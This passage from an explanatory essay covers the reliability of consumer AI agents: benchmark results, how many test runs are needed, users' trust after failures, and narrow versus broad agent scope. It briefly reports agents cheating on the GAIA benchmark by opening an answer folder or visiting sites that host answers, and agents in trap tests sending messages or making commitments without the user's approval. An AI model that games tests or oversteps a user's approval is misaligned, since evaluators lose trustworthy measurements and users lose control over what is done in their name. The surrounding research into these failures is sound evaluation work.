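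The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answers were in a folder that the agent could open, and some agents went straight to websites that host them. The researchers blocked these routes before the final version. In December 2025, they also withdrew one agent's results from Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* ranking because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test. A company that tests its own agent also needs to keep the test's tasks and answers away from it.

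### Objections to the study

The researchers acknowledge that the two tests cover a small part of what agents do. The results also differ between the tests, so a third might show a different trend. The researchers advise companies to build tests from their own tasks, which is sensible whatever the trend is.

The study also used only one *scaffold* per test, the software that supplies the model's instructions and tools. A different scaffold could make the same model look more or less reliable. The researchers plan to test others, such as Claude Code. Until then, the scores describe particular combinations of model and scaffold, and a builder can't assume they carry over to a product.

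A third objection is that an agent can score well on consistency by always failing. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeded only 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while another agent succeeded 71.1% of the time and scored 0.71. Rabanser and colleagues intended the measure to be independent of success, since predictable failures are easier to find and work around, and they want developers to report it alongside the success rate. That answers the objection for the consistency measure but is less convincing for the overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. A buyer could see the least accurate agent's overall score of 0.69 and conclude that the agent is moderately good.

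An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, so high accuracy might also make the issue moot. The researchers say this holds only near perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching. Whether it holds at lower accuracy depends on the task. A buyer could accept an agent that gets 95% of grocery orders right without knowing much about the pattern of its failures, but not one that pays 95% of rents correctly.

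The apparent pace of progress also depends on the scale. Rabanser and colleagues noted in their post about the first version that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They reject that forecast because they expect each further nine to be as hard as the last. The study doesn't test this expectation, since none of its agents is close to 99%.

### How many runs are enough

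An agent with success rate p gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability p^n. To show with 95% confidence that an agent meets a requirement, the builder needs enough runs that an agent exactly at the required rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

This gives 299 runs for 99% reliability and 2,995 for 99.9%. As a shortcut, if n runs produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n.

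| Task | Required success rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 75% | 11 | 18 |
| Restaurant | 67% | 8 | 13 |
| Flight | 96% | 74 | 117 |
| Bill | 99.9% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

A builder can test the first two tasks in an afternoon. Paying the bill is harder to test than the table suggests, because an agent that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail the test. An agent that fails once in 2,000 payments, half as often as the limit allows, has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance. The builder has to decide before starting how many failures to allow, because adding runs until the result looks good invalidates the stated confidence.

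Independence between runs is hard to achieve. A perfect score on the 26 airline tasks, with five runs each, would be 130 successes in a row, which seems to support a success rate of 97.7%. But if an agent tends to get the same result each time it repeats a task, the test provides little more than 26 independent observations, which support a rate of only 89%. Repeats show how consistent an agent is, but the builder needs many different examples of a kind of task to support a high success rate across it.

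The number of runs needed also grows with the agent's scope. If an agent handles twenty kinds of task and each needs 99.9% reliability, testing them separately takes 59,900 runs. Some unreliable kinds could still pass by luck, so 95% confidence in all twenty results at once would take almost 120,000 runs. The builder could instead spread 2,995 runs over all twenty, but each kind would get about 150, enough to show only 98% reliability. The agent could average 99.9% even if one kind of task failed one time in 50, as long as the others never failed.

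A company can afford to run the agent 59,900 times. GPT-5.1 cost 39 cents per airline task in OpenRouter's test, so all the runs would cost about $23,000, and the company would have to spend that again after each model change that affects every task. Writing the tasks is harder. Yao and colleagues ran each of their 115 shop tasks more than 40 times and examined those with low success rates to remove ambiguities, but later audits still found errors. Faulty tasks are also one reason METR doesn't report 99% horizons.

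This favours narrow products even if agents are no worse at broad jobs. A company whose agent does one kind of task can afford to test whether it is reliable, while a company whose agent does twenty may have to release it without knowing. The argument is weaker when mistakes cost little, because testing twenty tasks like the groceries would take only 220 runs in total.

### A test that counts both overstepping and giving up

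An agent can avoid harmful actions by doing very little, so a test of safety should also measure whether the agent completes its tasks. Measuring completion alone would favour agents that act recklessly. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) measured both on the same runs in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. They work for Wajo, which makes Fo, one of the assistants they tested.

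The test's simulated world has shops, clinics and airlines with websites, inboxes and phone lines, and friends and landlords who answer emails. The test includes 104 errands with setbacks, such as a discount code that appears only in the shopping cart. It also has 60 traps. In one, the user asks the assistant to "see what Dana thinks" of a draft that the user hasn't approved for sending, and the assistant should ask before sending it. Each trap has a matching control in which the user does want the message sent, so an assistant that refuses everything fails the controls. Every task ran three times.

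The researchers tested Fo with and without its guardrails, the checks that hold or edit a message before Fo sends it. For comparison, they also tested the popular open-source assistant OpenClaw and three models given one sentence of instructions.

| System | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation | Controls passed | Trap runs with the goal met and no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 59% | 95% | 48% |
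| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 72% | 94% | 56% |
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% | 50% |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% | 81% |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% | 85% |

Fo had most of its advantage before the guardrails were added, which suggests that the software around a model (its scaffold) can matter as much as the choice of model. This supports the objection that Princeton tested only one scaffold per test. Fo also interrupted its user more often than the plain models did. On the controls, where the answer was always yes, the simulated user replied to Fo 0.42 times per run, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 times for the plain models.

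The comparison favours Fo in ways that are hard to correct for. Wajo designed the product, the traps and the grading, and its guardrails target the kinds of mistake it put in the test. Where no guardrail applied, such as when someone proposed a meeting, Fo committed the user as readily as the version without guardrails did. OpenClaw also lacked some of Fo's tools, including a list for tracking open tasks. However, Olieslagers and colleagues named their main comparison before the runs, and they report results unfavourable to Fo, including that its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 in completed errands could be due to chance. They plan to release the test so that others can repeat it.

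The test is also too small and too noisy to show very high reliability. The researchers read the flagged violations and judged that none of Fo's 172 trap runs contained a clear harm. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with clear harm in up to 1.7% of such situations. The simulated user made the wrong decision 11% of the time, and the researchers excluded 32 runs in which this changed a grade.

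It still helps a buyer to know how many failures are mistakes and how many are safe stops. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Wajo (2026) reports that only 6% of Fo's runs ended in a mistake, and that it more often stopped to confirm details. Suppose an agent completes 71% of grocery orders, gets 6% wrong and stops on the other 23%, at a cost of $1 per attempt. With the earlier values for groceries, it would gain the user about $2.40 per order, although its success rate is below the required 75%. If every failure were a wrong order, it would lose the user 80 cents per order. With the same rates, an agent booking the flight would still lose the user money, because wrong bookings would cost $36 per attempt on average, twice what the successful ones bring in.

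## Predicting how users react to a failure

A builder can measure how often an agent fails by testing it, but keeping users also depends on how many of them experience a failure and how they react. In the earlier flight example, a provider that left customers to pay for errors could justify a confirmation screen only if each error cost it at least about $33 in future income.

### Failures in the first ten tasks

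Suppose an agent succeeds at each task with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a new user meets at least one failure in the first ten tasks is

1 − p^10

Suppose also that half of all failures make the user leave for good. The half is an assumption, not a measurement. After each task, the user then stays with probability (1 + p)/2, so the share of users who have left after ten tasks is

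1 − ((1 + p)/2)^10

| Success rate | Chance of a failure in ten tasks | Users gone if half of failures drive them away | Users gone if one failure in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 95% | 40% | 22% | 5% |
| 99% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time meets the break-even rule for groceries, but it would still lose 40% of households within ten orders if, as assumed, half of its failures drive a household away. Keeping users can therefore require a higher success rate than the break-even rule does, even for a task where mistakes do little harm. But the result depends heavily on the assumed share. When failures are rare, halving that share keeps about as many users as halving the failure rate.

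The formula also assumes that every user is equally likely to experience a failure. Suppose instead that an agent that is 95% reliable always fails for one household in 20, because it can't operate their local shop's website, and never fails for anyone else. Then only 5% of households see a failure, compared with 40% in the table. Nearly all the affected households will leave, but the provider loses about 5% of its users instead of 22%.

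Users also take longer to reach ten tasks in some jobs than in others. A household places ten grocery orders in ten weeks, while someone who flies twice a year takes five years to reach ten bookings. With an agent that gets 96% of tasks right, that traveller has only an 8% chance of a wrong booking in the first year.

### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments on whether people still rely on an algorithm after seeing its mistakes. In three of them, participants used application files to predict how successful business students had been. In the other two, they guessed how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to first see the model's results, a person's results, both or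 neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a person's (usually their own).

The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger for the students and almost twice as large for the airline rankings. Yet in all four experiments that tested this, participants were less likely to choose the model if they had seen its results. Most of those who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better. Seeing a person's larger errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person.

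The largest experiment had 1,036 participants. In *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of its published data, 57% of participants who had not seen the model's results chose the model, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing the results therefore changed the choice of roughly one person in seven. The reanalysis confirms the original calculations, but because it uses the same data, it can't show whether the effect would appear again with new participants.

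These participants saw a run of small errors, ten predictions that missed by about four places on average, whereas a user of a good agent sees one failure among many successes. The participants also chose only once and couldn't return to the model later. The experiment shows that seeing errors can turn people away from a better tool, but it doesn't show how long they stay away.

Later studies suggest that people don't always judge machines more harshly than humans. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) first asked 189 people to rate identical investment advice from either a human or an AI adviser. Participants trusted the AI slightly more (4.79 against 4.44 on a seven-point scale). In a second experiment, 294 people received three rounds of advice, and the second round turned out badly for two-thirds of them. Their trust fell sharply,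 but by the third round it was at least as high as at the start. This pattern did not differ significantly between human and AI advisers.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) studied advisers who had an AI assistant. People's willingness to return depended more on whether the adviser had made a mistake than on how the AI had been involved.

Dietvorst has also revised the explanation. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people put up with a human forecaster's bad misses because they want a better chance of an extremely accurate forecast, and may not dislike algorithms as such. That motive should be weaker for errands such as booking a table, because a booking for the right evening can't be made more accurate.

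In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool that produced diagrams and made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used the tool. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce use more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. A further analysis suggested that errors on easy diagrams did put off people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Many new users of a consumer agent may be such people.

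### Early errors and late errors

If an early failure does more harm than a late one, a provider should be most careful with new users. Nourani, King and Ragan tested whether it does in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), using a simulated system that named insects and spiders in photographs. Participants saw 40 photographs, each with a name and a highlighted area that supposedly explained the name. The system was wrong on 21 of them. Half the participants saw all the correct names first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust after every five photographs.

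The researchers analysed results from 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology for at least a year. Among these experienced participants, the 27 who saw the errors first trusted the system much less on average, and their trust stayed low even after the system started getting every name right. At the end, 11 of them said they strongly distrusted it, and only eight said their trust had grown. Those who saw the correct names first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared.

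The order made no significant difference to novices, who trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy. Nourani and colleagues think this was probably because novices could not recognise the errors. The same should apply to an agent's users. They know which milk they wanted, so a wrong carton in the first order will affect their trust in the agent. Few people know how long it takes to clear customs at an unfamiliar airport, so they may not notice that a connection is too short until the day of travel.

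The experiment is an extreme case, since an agent with even a 90% success rate would practically never start with 21 failures in a row. Three other studies are closer to ordinary use. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments on how people react to a substantial error by a predictive algorithm. An error at the start caused a large and lasting drop in how much people relied on the algorithm, while an error after longer use caused a smaller, temporary drop. The timing no longer made a significant difference when people had more control over how to use the predictions.

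Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Early errors made people follow the advice less, while late errors had no significant effect. Participants soon resumed following the advice after an early error, so the experiment supports the claim that early errors reduce reliance more than late ones, but not the claim that the reduction lasts.

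The third study seems to contradict both, but its result is what one would expect if trust falls after any error and then recovers, as Kahr and colleagues observed. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had checked for threats or harmful content. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image. Trust was lowest when a severe mistake came last, at 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when a minor one did. Participants rated their trust only once, after the final image, so those who saw the mistake first had seen 13 correct results since, while those who saw it last had seen none.

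Severity mattered in that study too. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The effect of a severe late mistake was clear only among people playing military operators, not among those moderating social media. A builder should therefore not rely on the departure model's assumption that a wrong flight and a wrong carton of milk drive away the same share of users.

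Recovery in these experiments also depends on people continuing to watch. Kahr's participants worked through all 14 cases whatever they thought of the advice, so they saw it improve. A customer who deletes an app after the first bad order never sees the good ones that would have followed. The experiments may therefore understate how long the effects of an early failure last when people can stop using the product.

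### What voice-assistant users did next

Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri give some evidence about products that people use at home and can abandon. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues collected 199 real failures from 107 users and sorted them into 12 kinds (*A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, 2023). They also interviewed 12 users and surveyed 268. Those surveyed read one failure of each kind and rated, from 0 to 100%, how confident they would be in the assistant afterwards. In the table below, "ability" means that the assistant generally responds accurately, and "good intentions" means that its makers designed it to do what users ask.

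| Failure | Confidence in ability | Confidence in good intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Takes an ambiguous request the wrong way | 62.6% | 67.9% |
| Starts up when nobody called it | 57.9% | 64.2% |
| Gives wrong information | 44.0% | 54.3% |
| Hears the request but does nothing | 43.2% | 50.7% |
| Keeps listening after the request has ended | 38.5% | 47.0% |

In the survey, people were most forgiving when their own request had been ambiguous, and tended to blame themselves. Wrong information did much more damage, and left people least confident that the assistant would not harm them. In one case, an assistant said a restaurant was open until 1 am, and the user drove there to find that it had closed at 11:30 pm. The researchers call this category "incorrect action", but it consists of wrong answers, so the survey doesn't show how people react when an assistant buys the wrong thing.

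In the survey, doing nothing hurt users' confidence in a voice assistant's ability about as much as giving wrong information did. A safe stop by an agent usually harms the user far less than a wrong action. But if users react to agents as they do to voice assistants, they could still lose confidence in the ability of an agent that stops often. The assistants in the survey failed silently, so an agent that explains why it stopped may do better.

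Participants were more willing to let the voice assistant play a song (3.29 out of 5) than text a colleague (2.34) or transfer money (1.56). Every scenario included a failure, so these scores can't show how much the failures lowered trust. Participants might have been nearly as reluctant to let a faultless assistant transfer money.

In the interviews, people often stopped using the assistant for a task it had failed at, kept using it for others, and later tried the first task again. One person whose assistant had picked the wrong contact made the next few calls by hand, and described needing to "build the trust back up and give it another try." Another had trouble finding a particular sweater through an assistant and relied on it less for such searches, but still used it to look for groceries. A few changes lasted longer, and one person had almost stopped dictating text messages.

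A provider loses much less when a user pauses after a failure than when the user leaves for good. Suppose a household orders groceries every week through an agent that gets 95% of orders right. If half of failures make a household leave for good, 73% of households are gone after a year, and the average household has placed about 29 of 52 possible orders. If that half of failures only makes the household do its own shopping for four weeks, it places about 47 orders. A provider that checks its figures a week after each failure might not be able to tell the two reactions apart.

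Whether customers leave for good or return also determines whether the confirmation screen for flights is worthwhile. If half of wrong bookings drive the customer away for good, the screen pays for itself when each of those customers would have made at least 14 more bookings, each earning the provider $5. If those customers skip only two bookings before returning, the average wrong booking costs the provider about $5 in future income, far below the $33 needed to justify the screen.

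The interviews probably make pauses look more common than they are. All 12 people interviewed still used a voice assistant at least weekly, and eight used one daily. Anyone who had given up after an early failure would not have qualified. Baughan and colleagues acknowledge that such frequent users probably forgive errors more easily than others, and cite earlier research in which some people abandoned their assistants.

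### From lost trust to lost users

Most of these studies measured trust or willingness to follow advice within a single session. The participants did not lose their own money to a wrong purchase, and the researchers did not follow new customers to see who stayed. The studies make it plausible that an early failure drives some users away from an agent that acts for them, but none isolates that effect or provides a figure to replace the assumed one-half.

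Total user numbers can't reveal that figure either. ChatGPT's agent lost users after its launch, for example, but people may leave because a product is slow or because they have few errands to give it. Comparing customers who experienced a failure with those who didn't can also mislead. People with complicated requests experience more failures, and they might have left anyway because the agent saves them little time.

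A provider could get better evidence from failures that have nothing to do with the customer. If a shop's website breaks for an afternoon, the customers whose first order failed should otherwise resemble those who ordered the day before. The provider could then compare how many in each group order again over the next three months or so, since a week would be too short to distinguish customers who have left from those who have paused. About 300 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise in departures from 20% to 30%.

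### When success stops people checking

Users who have seen only good results from an agent may stop looking for bad ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that people with high trust accept more wrong recommendations, while people with low trust reject more correct ones.

The insect experiment gives some evidence of this. Experienced participants who saw the correct names first estimated the system's accuracy to be higher than those who saw the wrong ones first, although both groups saw the same 40 results. Participants also tended to study the system's explanations when they noticed an error, but not necessarily when they thought the system was right, which makes mistakes that look correct easy to miss.

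Ten successes in a row give a user little reason to relax. The test for groceries requires 11, and the test for the flight requires 74. An agent that books one flight in 20 wrongly still has a 60% chance of getting the first ten right.

If people check less as an agent improves, a better agent can do more harm. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of tasks and its user catches 95% of the mistakes. Then 0.5% of tasks end in an uncaught mistake. If an improved version fails on 1% of tasks but the user no longer checks anything, that figure doubles to 1%.

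It can still be sensible to stop checking an agent's work. Spending 30 seconds reading an order before it goes through costs 25 cents for a user who values their time at $30 an hour. If a grocery agent is 99% reliable and each mistake loses $15, even a perfect check saves only 15 cents per order on average. If a 99.9% reliable agent pays the $2,000 rent, a perfect check saves $2 per payment. It is therefore worth checking the rent but not the groceries, although the rent agent fails much less often. Someone who judges only by how often things have gone wrong would check the groceries instead. Asking users for approval won't necessarily help, since they may approve without reading.

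### Repairing trust

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) tested three kinds of apology from a chatbot that had made a mistake with 162 participants: a routine apology, an empathetic one and one that explained the error. According to the abstract, people generally preferred the explanation. The study asked which response people liked better, which doesn't show whether they would use the chatbot again.

Another experiment, described by the German university TU Dortmund, measured actual use after a simulated failure. AI agents tried to win back 261 people. Some used human-like methods, such as apologies and follow-up questions, while others explained the system's behaviour or showed what could have led to a different result. Both approaches restored stated trust to a similar degree, but significantly more people kept using the system after an explanation, a difference that a satisfaction survey alone would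 not have shown.

Han and Ko also gave half of the people who received the bad advice a short explanation of its cause and the system's limits. Their trust rose more between the second and third rounds than that of people who got no explanation, but the two groups finished almost level, at 4.75 and 4.73. The larger rise must therefore be due mainly to a steeper fall in that group's trust in the second round, before it received the explanation. Trust also rose from the first round to the third among people who never saw an error, so some of the recovery may have come from getting used to the adviser.

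An agent that detects its own mistake can try to correct it before the user complains. Baughan and colleagues cite an experiment in which voice assistants that did this made a much better impression, but a worse one if they "corrected" something that was already right. An agent that keeps asking whether it bought the right milk may also make a worse impression.

Giving users some control may reduce the damage a failure does. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This is consistent with *When Algorithms Err*, which found that the timing of errors mattered less when users had more control. A grocery agent could, for example, let the user change the basket before it orders, though careless changes might add errors.

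Unlike an apology, a refund removes part of the user's loss. The three experiments on apologies and explanations did not test refunds, but a refund could pay for itself by keeping a customer. If a grocery customer is worth $60 in future income, refunding the $15 loss from a bad order is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the customer stays by at least 25 percentage points. Refunding a $400 flight would have to save at least 80 future bookings that each earn the provider $5, and few travellers will ever make that many. A provider can therefore justify refunding small losses by the customers it keeps, but it needs another reason to refund large ones, such as a legal duty or its reputation with other customers.

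The voice-assistant users mostly rebuilt their trust without any help from the provider. They went back to easy tasks, such as playing music, or tried the failed task in a slightly different form. Similarly, after an agent gets a flight booking wrong, its user might let it reorder groceries for a few weeks before asking it to book another flight. This is an advantage of a broader product, because an agent that only books flights has no lower-stakes task on which its user can give it a second chance.

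## Choosing how many kinds of task the agent may do

A builder who has measured an agent's success rate on each task can calculate which tasks to allow. Suppose an agent gets 98% of grocery orders right, 95% of restaurant bookings, 93% of flights and 99.5% of bills. Suppose also that it is free to use, and that the values and losses are the same as in the earlier calculation of required success rates.

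| Task | Required success rate | Agent's success rate | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 75% | 98% | Gain of $4.60 |
| Restaurant | 67% | 95% | Gain of $8.50 |
| Flight | 96% | 93% | Loss of $18.75 |
| Bill | 99.9% | 99.5% | Loss of $8.01 |

For the flight, average gains from successes are $23.25 (0.93 × $25) and average losses from failures are $42 (0.07 × $600). If a user delegates one task of each type, the broad agent loses them $13.66 on average. An agent that does only the groceries and the restaurant gains them $13.10. Both agents average about 96% success, so they would look equal in a test that reports only the average.

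The builder has to compare each task's success rate with the rate that task requires, so keeping the tasks with the highest success rates doesn't work either. The bill and the groceries have the highest rates, but an agent that did only these would average almost 99% and lose $3.41 on each pair. The restaurant booking fails ten times as often as the bill, yet it is the most profitable of the four tasks.

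In this example, the cost of errors is the only reason to limit the agent to fewer kinds of task. If every failure cost $15, as a bad grocery order does, all four tasks would be worth delegating at the same success rates.

### Why the broad agent can look better

Most households order groceries more often than they fly. Suppose a household places 52 grocery orders a year, books 12 restaurant tables and two flights, and pays the rent 12 times. It now gains about $208 a year on average from the broad agent, because the gains on groceries and restaurants exceed the losses on flights and rent. It gains about $341 from the two-task agent.

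In about four years out of five, the broad agent makes no mistake with either the flights or the rent, and saves $74 more than the narrow one. In the remaining years it loses $600, $2,000 or more. A household that compared the two agents for a year would therefore probably choose the wrong one.

The builder can restrict a task instead of excluding it, as with the earlier $500 limit on bills. At a 99.5% success rate, paying a bill breaks even when a failure costs $398. Misdirecting a $200 bill costs only $230, so the user gains an average of 84 cents on each bill of that size. For the flight, the builder could allow only refundable fares. If a wrong booking then takes an hour of the user's time, worth $30, the average result changes from a loss of $18.75 to a gain of about $21.

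### The costliest action an agent can take

The table treats the four tasks as separate, but an agent that can make bank transfers for one task may be able to make them during another. Suppose the broad agent sometimes misunderstands a grocery request and sends $2,000 to the wrong account. If this happens once in 1,000 orders, the average loss is $2 per order, almost half of what the agent gains on groceries, and if it happens once in 435 orders, the loss cancels the gain.

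Operator's purchase of the eggs was a mild example of this. The costliest action an agent can take therefore affects how reliable it must be at every task, including low-stakes ones. A builder can reduce this risk and still let the agent pay bills by using ordinary software, outside the model's control, to allow transfers only during that task.

A company that holds a whole product to one standard of reliability faces a similar problem. If the agent may pay the rent, the standard has to be 99.9%, and the company will hold back a grocery feature that falls short of it, even though that feature needs only 75%.

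### Differences that users can't see

Success at one kind of task is a poor guide to success at another, as the τ-bench scores also show. Yet a user who has watched an agent place ten grocery orders correctly may well ask it to book a flight next. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) compares Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on professional tasks from many fields. Both averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but below 25% in education, an order few users would have guessed.

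Choosing the model with the best overall score doesn't solve this. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) covers six kinds of agent. Using the same scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 74.0 and GPT-5.2 Pro averaged 69.7, but GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores ranged from 57.5 to 83.0, did better on two of the six.

With a narrow product, users don't have to guess what works, because the builder can afford to test everything on offer.

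### Open requests

A restaurant-booking agent needs the place, date, time and number of people, and it can ask for whatever is missing. A broad agent must first work out which task the user wants. "Sort out dinner on Friday" could mean booking a table, ordering ingredients or replying to a friend's invitation.

Suppose the broad agent identifies the right task 97% of the time, and a wrong guess costs as much as any other failure. Its success rate then falls from 98% to about 95% on groceries, and from 93% to about 90% on flights. The drops are similar in size, but on average they cost the user 59 cents per grocery order and $17 per flight. Ambiguity about the task is therefore a much stronger reason to keep flights out of a broad agent than to keep groceries out.

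### Whether more tools make an agent less accurate

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing narrow and broad agents. It tested ten models on 496 problems from seven existing tests of web search, programming, reasoning and tool use. The models first attempted the problems with only the tools for the relevant field. They then tried again with tools from every field in one shared pool, so they had to identify the kind of problem themselves.

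With the shared pool, the average scores of all ten models fell by 7% to 31% of their original values. GPT-5's average score fell from 60.9 to 47.1, and its success rate on customer-service tasks fell from 60% to 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least affected, with its average score falling from 48.4 to 45.0.

A few results improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 16% to 23% on BrowseComp, a difficult test of web research. The researchers found that models had used tools from other fields effectively. For example, one agent that needed details of an AI model looked it up in a model directory and found far more than an agent restricted to web search did. Removing tools that seem irrelevant can therefore remove some useful ones.

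Other experiments suggest that part of the damage comes from showing the model too many tools at once. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) lists choosing the wrong tool among the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on an internal test rose from 79.5% to 88.1% when it could search for the tools it needed instead of reading every description at the start. In a study at Meta, *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools, and 93.1% when the number varied with the request and was usually smaller.

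Showing the model only a few tools at a time can let a product offer many kinds of task, but it doesn't always work. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 47 tasks in a set of simulated applications with more than 300 tools. Irrelevant tools clearly hurt the older GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but did little harm to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4. Gemini 3 Flash completed 55% of tasks when it saw every tool, but only 37% when it had to search for them and 28% when it got a shortlist of 60.

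This is probably because the tools in *ComplexMCP* depend on one another. Sending a message might first require unblocking the contact, and a search for "send message" may not find the unblocking tool. Shortlists seem to help when a request needs one obvious tool and to hurt when it needs several connected ones.

In the most widespread failure in *ComplexMCP*, agents tended to assume that nothing was left over from earlier activity. One agent added items to a shopping cart and checked out without looking at what was already there, so it also bought a banana left from before. This kind of failure had little to do with the number of tools, and an agent that only bought groceries could make the same mistake.

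Some of the evidence that extra tools make agents perform worse is weaker than it looks. In *GuardianAgentBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.2 in scenarios with one tool and 62.3 in those with seven, but the scenarios with more tools may have been harder. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on tasks for which more tools were available even when it couldn't use any of them and had to click through the ordinary interface, which suggests that those tasks were harder for other reasons.

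The penalty also depends on the model. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) estimates that GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing among skills (written procedures for particular jobs) halves when the library reaches about 84 of them. In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and found that going from one installed skill to ten mainly affected the weaker models, and that adding more skills made little further difference.

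Training can even reverse the loss of accuracy that comes with adding tools. *TimeART* (2026) describes a model trained to use 21 tools for analysing time-series data. Its accuracy rose from 48.5% with five tools to 57.1% with all 21, while an untrained model's fell from 43.5% to 40.3%.

Access to more information can similarly make an agent less reliable. In *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026), two industry experts helped to set eight tasks in a reconstructed pharmaceutical company. Three recent models met 76.7% of the grading criteria when an expert had picked out the relevant files, typically nine of them, and 68.0% when they could see everything the employee in that job could see, often 775 files. When the agents found the evidence they needed, they did about equally well in both conditions, so the difference came from finding it. However, the experts chose the files for a task they already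 knew, which a builder who has to set an agent's access in advance can't do.

Together, these experiments suggest that adding tools and task types often makes an agent somewhat less accurate, and that better models and software reduce this loss. Whether the remaining loss matters depends on the task. One percentage point in the success rate is worth 20 cents on a grocery order, $6.25 on a flight and $20 on the rent.

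### What companies had deployed by 2025

The most detailed evidence about agents in actual use comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Their main survey results cover only the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use.

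In 68% of these deployed systems, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it ran for fewer than five. Of the 20 agents in the case studies, 16 followed fixed workflows, in which the developers set the sequence of tasks and the agent decided only how to do each one. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that team confined the agent to an isolated test environment.

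Many teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. Six of the 20 gave their agents read-only access. One such agent investigates failures in online services and proposes a plan, but leaves an engineer to carry it out. Of the surveyed systems, 52% mainly served the company's own employees. Teams said they often released an agent internally first, because errors there have milder consequences and a colleague can step in.

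The interviews support the claim that builders narrow an agent's job because they can't otherwise make the agent reliable enough. Teams said they chose fixed workflows for control and reliability. In the survey, 38% ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge, more than any other category.

The interviews also show how much work it takes to test an agent on a new type of task. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no standard set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring. Regulated fields often had no public test data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Teams whose clients each had their own tools couldn't use the same test for every client.

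However, limiting an agent's steps does not limit the kinds of task it may do. An agent could run for five steps on any of a hundred kinds of task, or for 200 steps on just one. Teams also limited steps to keep response times down, a reason unrelated to the consequences of errors.

The sample has serious limits too. Pan and colleagues found participants largely through their own professional networks and at events about agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Every survey question was optional, and only 60 people answered the one about steps. Even if those 60 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 56% to 80%. Only 29 people ranked the challenges.

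The study also covers only agents that reached users or a late pilot. It can't show that narrow agents survive more often than broad ones, because it doesn't include agents that companies abandoned. If almost everyone built narrow agents, most of the failures may have been narrow too.

*Measuring Agents in Production* appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, but its data are from 2025. They are at least a year old, which is a long time for this technology. Many of the interviewed teams used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, and some of the teams' limits may reflect what those models could do. There seems to be no newer survey that covers the same questions in as much detail.

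### The decline of ChatGPT agent

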